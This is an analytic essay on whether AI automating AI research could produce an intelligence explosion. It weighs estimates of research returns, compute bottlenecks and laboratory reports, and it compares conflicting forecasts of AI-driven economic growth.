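When research effort grows steadily, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For algorithms of all kinds, Forethought estimates that efficiency grows 28 percent a year and programming work about 7 percent, which gives an r of 4. Estimates for AI are mostly lower. *Estimating Idea Production* (Ege Erdil and two colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods, studies computer chess, among other fields. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) and *How quick and big would a software intelligence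 explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) use data on AI itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) adds a new estimate and compares it with theirs.

| Source | Field | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | AI, several sources combined | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
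| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

These estimates are all far above the ratio for the whole economy, so AI research is a much better candidate for an explosion than research in general. But only the range for language models lies entirely above 1, and Ho and Whitfill stress how imperfect their measures of effort and progress are. Analysts often measure effort by counting researchers, whose average ability may have changed as the field grew. Many also measure progress by the cost of training a model to a given standard, but the number of AI systems that can work as researchers depends on the cost of running a trained model.

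Davidson and Houlden also guessed how large an explosion would be, giving it about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one. These percentages are based more on judgement than on measurement, and a reader on the forum LessWrong objected that half of the inputs to one of the estimates came from asking five laboratory employees to guess.

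### Can thinking replace experiments?

AI companies used far more computing power each year in the period these estimates cover, so some of the progress credited to additional researchers may have come from additional chips, which let them run more experiments. If the number of chips stopped growing, a million AI researchers would have to share the existing chips. Forethought's best guess for r is between 1 and 4, or between 0.5 and 2 when hardware is fixed.

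Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this objection in equations. They treat research effort as a combination of thinking and computing power for experiments, with an elasticity of substitution σ between the two. If σ is above 1, good thinking can make up for missing experiments, and an explosion requires only that r be above 1. If σ is below 1, fixed computing power caps research effort no matter how many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require φ above 1, which would mean that progress would have accelerated even with a constant number of human researchers. They consider that implausible.

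When σ is exactly 1, the condition is

φ + (1 − γ) · λ > 1,

where γ is computing's share of research costs. With λ = 1 and φ = 0.3, r is 1.43, which looks high enough. But if half of the costs go to computing, the left-hand side is only 0.8 and progress slows down.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. That gives a σ of 2.58, which would make thinking and computing good substitutes.

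They then counted experiments instead of computing power. Some ideas work in small models but fail in large ones, so researchers may have to test them at close to full scale. As the leading models grew, such tests became more expensive even though computing became cheaper. With this change, the same 27 observations give a σ of −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

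The data are too weak to choose between these results. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its models. That assumption holds the number of full-scale experiments constant, which is an especially serious problem for the second estimate. The headcounts also include staff who do no research.

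The answer depends most on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Automated researchers could also catch errors before an experiment starts and stop unpromising ones early. But no one has shown that small experiments are enough for the most important discoveries. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review of the evidence, says it is unclear whether experiments must grow along with the leading models. It adds that a shortage of data could slow progress more in some fields than in others.

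Training a leading model also often takes several months. Forethought replies that companies can use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and still allow a model ten times larger. Training time would then delay an explosion but not prevent it.

### Better researchers or just more of them?

Under the condition on r, many weak researchers count the same as one excellent researcher. Tadepalli points out that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore divides AI research into tasks, as Aghion and colleagues did, and separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much of that work a chip can do.

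An explosion requires both AI's efficiency and its capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks AI can't do limit growth. If only capability improves, companies have to spread the same chips over more and more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both values must be above 1.

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grows about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates, measured in logarithms, is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

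He gets 3.45 for capability, which he measures using METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that AI completes half the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. He calculates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the remaining work.

At that pace, the share of AI research that only people can do would fall by more than 90 percent a year, which is hard to believe for research as a whole. METR's tasks have clear goals and measurable results, so they are probably a poor guide to how quickly AI will learn to choose research directions. If so, the estimate for capability is too high.

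Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. He warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion. Published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten, and none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, and a shortage of it could prevent an explosion even if both conditions hold.

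Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that can reach only the low branches of an apple tree. If h is the share of all possible improvements within AI's reach, the share that nobody has found yet is

h · e^(−H−M) + (1 − h) · e^(−H),

where H measures how much people have searched and M how much machines have. Suppose that h is 0.6 and people have already found half of everything. Agents can then reduce the undiscovered share from 50 percent to 20 percent, but no amount of further searching by the same agents will reduce it any more. Each new generation of AI brings a jump in progress, followed by a return to the human pace.

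Their examples from early 2026 fit this pattern. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a program that trains a small language model. In two days it found about 20 that helped, which together cut training time by 11 percent. In a public contest to train a similar model faster, one human invention, a new training method called Muon, cut the time by 21 percent, while two contributions from AI systems cut it by about 1 percent each.

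AI has since solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, so it can probably find much harder ideas now. This is compatible with the model, which produces a jump whenever AI gets better. The jumps turn into an explosion only if each doubling of an agent's ability uncovers enough improvements to more than double the ability of the next generation. That depends on how many improvements are just slightly too hard for today's agents to find.

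### What the laboratories report

AI already does much of the work at AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI is speeding up the company's research but can't yet develop its own successor. By May 2026, AI had written more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, according to a passage quoted in Pouladian's *The bottleneck migrates*. But the amount of code is a poor measure of progress, because AI has raised programmers' output of code far more than their output of finished software.

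Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, as Decrypt reported in "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Its internal index of AI capability rose at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

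A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's "Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases" (November 2026). The two statements don't necessarily conflict. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) notes that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others use it only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

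The best evidence of a recent acceleration is the record of pretraining loss that OpenAI published in November 2026. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated in "Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss" (November 2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power, would suggest a slowdown. The loss figures alone can't show how much of the acceleration came from AI systems doing research and how much from people or additional chips.

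The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its AI forecasts earlier in "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026), mainly because of an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. All of the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress.

Even an accurate measurement of such a speed-up is not enough to estimate r. Suppose AI triples research effort at a laboratory. If r is 0.7 and AI gets no better at research after that, software efficiency eventually reaches 3^0.7, or about 2.2, times what it would otherwise have been, which is a level effect. An explosion requires the better software to raise research effort again, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of discovery. METR regards this link from capability back to the pace of research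 as the most uncertain part of the loop. It finds no overwhelming evidence that a shortage of data, chips or experiments would stop an acceleration, and it wants laboratories to publish more of what they know.

### From better AI to a richer economy

Suppose an explosion does happen, and the same chips can do a thousand times as much thinking. If research in other fields required only thinking, and AI did all of it, research effort across the economy would rise a thousandfold. With r between 0.29 and 0.4 for the economy, the stock of ideas would eventually be 7 to 16 times as large as otherwise. Growth of 2 percent a year would take more than a century to produce the same increase.

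But if weak links such as clinical trials account for half of research spending and σ is 0.5, the gain is only ten to fourteen years of growth. A further thousandfold improvement in AI would add almost nothing. Weak links in production limit the gains similarly. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would transform growth, but automating research alone may not.

Better software could also help remove these limits by improving chips and the rest of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this with a network of sectors in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors makes growth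 explode within six years.

A simpler calculation with only software and chips shows why 5 percent can matter so much. Davidson's estimates of r for hardware are about 5 to 7, though he may have overestimated them. Bloom and colleagues' φ of 0.8 for chips also implies an r of 5 if λ is 1. Suppose that companies keep spending the same amount on chips and that σ is 1. If AI does a share a_S of software research and a share a_H of chip research, progress explodes when

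a_S · r_S + a_H · r_H > 1,

where r_S and r_H are the values of r for software and chips. If r_S is 0.8, fully automating software research is not enough. If AI also does 5 percent of chip research and r_H is 5, the total rises to 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05, and the loop explodes.

Such results assume that σ is 1, which rules out bottlenecks. In World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson and his co-authors calculate that growth becomes fully explosive above a threshold of 13 percent of tasks automated, and acknowledge that this figure depends on the assumption. They expect bottlenecks to be important in practice but show that AI could overcome them by taking over new tasks quickly enough. Software therefore has to both improve rapidly and keep taking over work in chip factories, laboratories and other places where experiments and construction take time.

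## Why do forecasts of growth from AI differ so much?

Forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Part of the gap exists because some forecasters predict TFP and others GDP, and some give a ten-year average while others give the rate in a single fast year. But even forecasters who predict the same thing with the same equation can disagree by a factor of ten.

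### One formula, two forecasts

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu forecast that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel forecast about 0.7 points. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs. Both used the formula

TFP gain = share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks worth automating × average cost saving × labour's share of costs.

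Acemoglu's inputs give

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066,

or 0.66 percent over the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel's give

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068,

or 6.8 percent. Multiplying the first two numbers shows that firms use AI in 4.6 percent of the economy in Acemoglu's forecast and in 30 percent in the other. Most of the tenfold gap comes from this difference in how widely firms use AI. The savings where they do use it differ by a factor of only 1.6.

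Both sets of inputs date from before AI agents could do long tasks on their own. Acemoglu took his 23 percent from research on computer vision, which is a poor guide to what companies can now profitably automate. Korinek and colleagues still use his estimate as a benchmark for their mildest scenario.

The formula counts only the savings from doing existing tasks more cheaply, which is a level effect, and leaves out any faster production of ideas. With λ = 1, the hours that scientists say AI saves them could add about 1.5 percent to the stock of ideas in ten years, more than twice the total gain Acemoglu forecasts for the decade. This omission matters much less for Aghion and Bunel's forecast.

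### Forecasts in 2026

Korinek and colleagues use a similar formula in their three scenarios for 2030, to which they attach no probabilities. AI does 4 percent of the economy's tasks in the modest scenario, 12 percent in the substantial one and nearly a third in the extreme one, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). GDP in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 and 32 percent higher, respectively, than it would be without AI. In the extreme scenario, unemployment is nearly 12 percent.

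The corresponding growth rates are 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 percent a year, the economist Diane Coyle reports in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). Growth reaches 15 percent in the last case because almost all of the 32 percent increase comes after 2027. Spread evenly over six years, that increase would add only 4.7 points a year.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas consider annual growth of 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline and think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They contrast this with three higher figures. Dario Amodei's is 10 to 15 percent. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in "Situational Awareness" that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more in the decade ahead. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll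 and Imas read as growth of 100 percent a year. At the low end, Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists a 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast of an extra 1.5 percentage points a year.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Horizon | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points of extra TFP growth a year | Ten years | Cost savings on existing tasks |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 points of extra TFP growth a year | Ten years | Same formula, higher inputs |
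| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points of extra growth a year | Ten years after wide adoption | Estimates of which jobs AI can affect |
| Korinek and colleagues | GDP growth of 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 percent | 2030 | Model with three scenarios |
| Moll and Imas | GDP growth of 4 to 5 percent | 10 to 15 years | Judgement, informed by growth theory |
| Amodei | GDP growth of 10 to 15 percent | Not specified | Public statement |
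| Aschenbrenner | GDP growth of 30 percent or more | The decade ahead | Essay |

Surveys give lower numbers. In one reported in March 2026, the median forecast was GDP growth of 2.5 percent a year in every group polled, which included academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, successful forecasters and the general public. Official and private forecasters usually assume about 2 percent for the medium run. Even when asked to suppose that AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks, experts in the survey expected only around 4 percent. The typical AI company employee therefore seems to expect much less growth than the industry's best-known figures.

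Forecasts also depend on what people are asked. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do, how widely people would use it and how much it would raise productivity. From the median answers, the model projected GDP 8 percent higher by 2030, close to the substantial scenario. People who are asked directly for a growth rate may start from the usual 2 percent and add a little.

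Moll is also betting that growth will not reach 15 percent by 2033. In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho stake $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. At those odds, the bet favours MacAskill's side if the chance of such growth is above 20 percent.

### Five conditions for explosive growth

Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold at once, and they doubt that all of them will. They do not dispute the theory, and they show that a textbook growth model can explode when capital replaces labour. They also describe themselves as "extremely bullish" on AI.

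One assumption behind forecasts of rapid growth is that automation spreads quickly through the whole economy. Epoch AI replies that partial automation could be enough. In GATE, its simulation of AI investment and automation, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, though growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent. Growth also reaches double digits in the extreme scenario of a separate model by Korinek and colleagues, with about a third of tasks automated.

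The speed of automation matters more. If the extreme scenario's 32 percent increase in GDP took 30 years instead of six, it would add only 0.9 percentage points a year to growth. Neither model can show how fast companies will adopt AI, and most American firms still use it lightly or not at all.

Moll and Imas also say that people must keep spending heavily on what machines produce. Otherwise spending shifts to work that only people can do, as it does under Baumol's cost disease. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives the best reply. It calls work a bottleneck if growth can't continue without it, and supplementary if growth can. Generating electricity would presumably be a bottleneck, and acting in a play supplementary. If AI can do all economically valuable work, the economy automates every bottleneck, and output then grows with computing power even if people still do some of the supplementary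 work. This reply is convincing only for AI that can do everything, including physical work. It also assumes that people will accept machines in these jobs. If patients insist on human nurses, for example, nursing remains a bottleneck.

The next condition is that somebody buys the output and firms invest in producing it. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) warns in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, that large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes to investment. The consumer market that makes AI innovation profitable could then shrink. By contrast, according to Anthropic's summary of their work, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model scenarios in which output doubles while wages collapse. In standard growth models, the owners of machines either consume their income or invest it in more machines, so total spending need not fall with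 wages.

That reply holds only if owners find enough worth investing in. In a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, automation produces growth of either 11.7 or 2.2 percent a year, depending on how saving responds (EconoTimes, *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%*, 2026). The model of Korinek and colleagues also leaves out that laid-off workers may spend less and so cause further layoffs. Growth is therefore uncertain even if automation is fast, because owners may not find enough worth investing in.

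Moll and Imas also require that AI-driven cyberattacks not destroy much economic value. Erdil and Besiroglu do not answer this directly, but they conclude that neither regulation nor the difficulty of making AI do what people intend decisively rules out explosive growth. Their conclusion is also plausible for isolated attacks, because fast growth would quickly make up the loss. If an attack destroyed a tenth of GDP, an economy growing at 15 percent a year would recover in about nine months, compared with more than five years at 2 percent. Attacks would do more lasting damage to growth if they happened repeatedly, or if governments and companies responded by restricting AI.

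The last condition is explosive growth in technology because AI automates research. Some people who expect explosive economic growth think this condition is unnecessary. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that research contributes less to growth than people assume and is harder to automate than it looks. Erdil and Besiroglu find that the prediction of explosive growth holds even without increasing returns, because the number of AI workers can grow so quickly. Suppose machines do all the work, every $100 of machines produces $50 of output a year, and the economy invests 40 percent of its output in more machines. Even with no new ideas, the stock of machines then grows by 20 percent a year, before wear and tear.

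The extreme scenario supports this reply, since growth reaches 15 percent there with very little help from faster discovery. Moll and Imas are therefore wrong to treat explosive technology growth as necessary for a few years of double-digit growth, though it would affect how long such growth could last. If each of the five conditions had an independent 70 percent chance of holding, dropping the one on technology growth would raise the probability of meeting them all from 17 percent to 24 percent. In practice the conditions are not independent, since very capable AI would make several of them more likely at once.

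### Demand and measurement

Coyle objects that most forecasters estimate how much AI could increase production but seldom consider what people would want the extra output for. In the mid-nineteenth century, people had to work three hours to buy an hour of good reading light, but by the late twentieth century they had to work less than half a second. Electricity generation is now about 2 percent of British GDP, and printing is 0.5 percent. Coyle expects AI's share of GDP to shrink in the same way as its output becomes cheap, while growth shifts towards human relationships and other things that are still scarce.

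Electricity's small share of GDP today doesn't mean it added little to growth, because it made possible many products that people now buy instead of light. But Coyle is right that making light even cheaper would hardly raise GDP now. The analogy between electricity and AI is weakest if AI can also identify new needs and develop products to meet them, which electricity could not do. Her objection would then apply only to needs that people want other people, rather than AI, to meet.

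GDP could also miss much of what AI provides. If a household stops paying an accountant $300 to do its tax return and gets the same help from a free chatbot, GDP falls by $300 unless the household spends the money on something else. Similarly, if a new drug costs $500 and is worth $50,000 to the patient, GDP includes only the $500. Korinek and colleagues put no value on people's use of AI at home, which is largely outside GDP. A forecast of slow GDP growth is therefore compatible with a large improvement in people's lives, and Moll could win his bet in a world that MacAskill would consider transformed.

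### What has AI added so far?

The clearest effect of AI on American GDP so far comes from spending on data centres and their equipment, about $840 billion a year. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how the economy would have differed without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, data-centre spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. But about 1 percentage point of that paid for imported equipment, which doesn't count towards American GDP, so the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent.

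The accompanying rise in share prices made people richer and more willing to spend. Including this effect, the total increase in the level of GDP since mid-2024 was about 0.6 percent, which added less than 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. Furman calculates that an end to both booms would reduce growth in the following year by about half a percentage point.

His estimate covers only extra demand, not productivity gains from using AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), Federal Reserve economists look for those gains. American productivity growth has risen in recent years, but they attribute the rise mostly to factors that predate generative AI. They find that AI has had small effects so far, and expect large and lasting ones later. The figures to date are lower than most forecasts for 2030, but they don't rule out even the extreme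 scenario, because little happens in it before 2027.

### What do forecasters actually disagree about?

Theory explains less of the disagreement than one might expect. Moll and Imas accept that the models allow explosive growth, and Erdil and Besiroglu rely on the same kind of models. The two real theoretical disputes are whether a forecast should include faster production of ideas, which Acemoglu's formula omits, and whether demand will keep up with what machines can produce.

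Disagreements over parameters matter more. These parameters include the share of tasks worth automating, the response of saving, and σ. Economists can measure them at least roughly, and better data should narrow the range of forecasts.

Forecasters also disagree about what AI will be able to do. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* links the extreme scenario to AI systems that improve themselves. Someone who expects such systems by 2028 has good reason to choose higher inputs. But this can't explain the whole dispute, since Moll and Imas expect rapid progress in AI and still forecast growth of 4 to 5 percent.

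The remaining disagreement comes from beliefs that people held before they considered AI. Matt Clancy, an economist who doubts that growth will explode, argues this in Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026). In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 forecasters with excellent records and 80 AI experts how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15 percent in at least one year before 2100. The median forecaster said 5 percent and the median expert said 25 percent. After the two groups read each other's arguments, the forecasters' median fell to 2.5 percent and the experts' median did not change. In a follow-up, 22 people with opposing views on AI each spent 20 to 80 hours studying the other side's case, and their forecasts still did not converge.

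Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu had already debated the question in *The Great Inflection?* in Asterisk. Besiroglu pointed to past accelerations in growth and noted that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10 percent a year. Those countries show that an economy can build factories and retrain workers fast enough to grow at that rate. But they were adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, so they are weak evidence about how fast the leading economies can grow.

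Clancy concludes that both sides' arguments are too weak to change many minds. Suppose some evidence is twice as likely if a growth explosion is coming as if one isn't. Someone who gives an explosion a 2.5 percent chance should move to about 5 percent, and someone who starts at 25 percent should move to 40 percent. To reach even odds, the first person would need evidence 39 times as likely if an explosion is coming, and the second would need evidence three times as likely.
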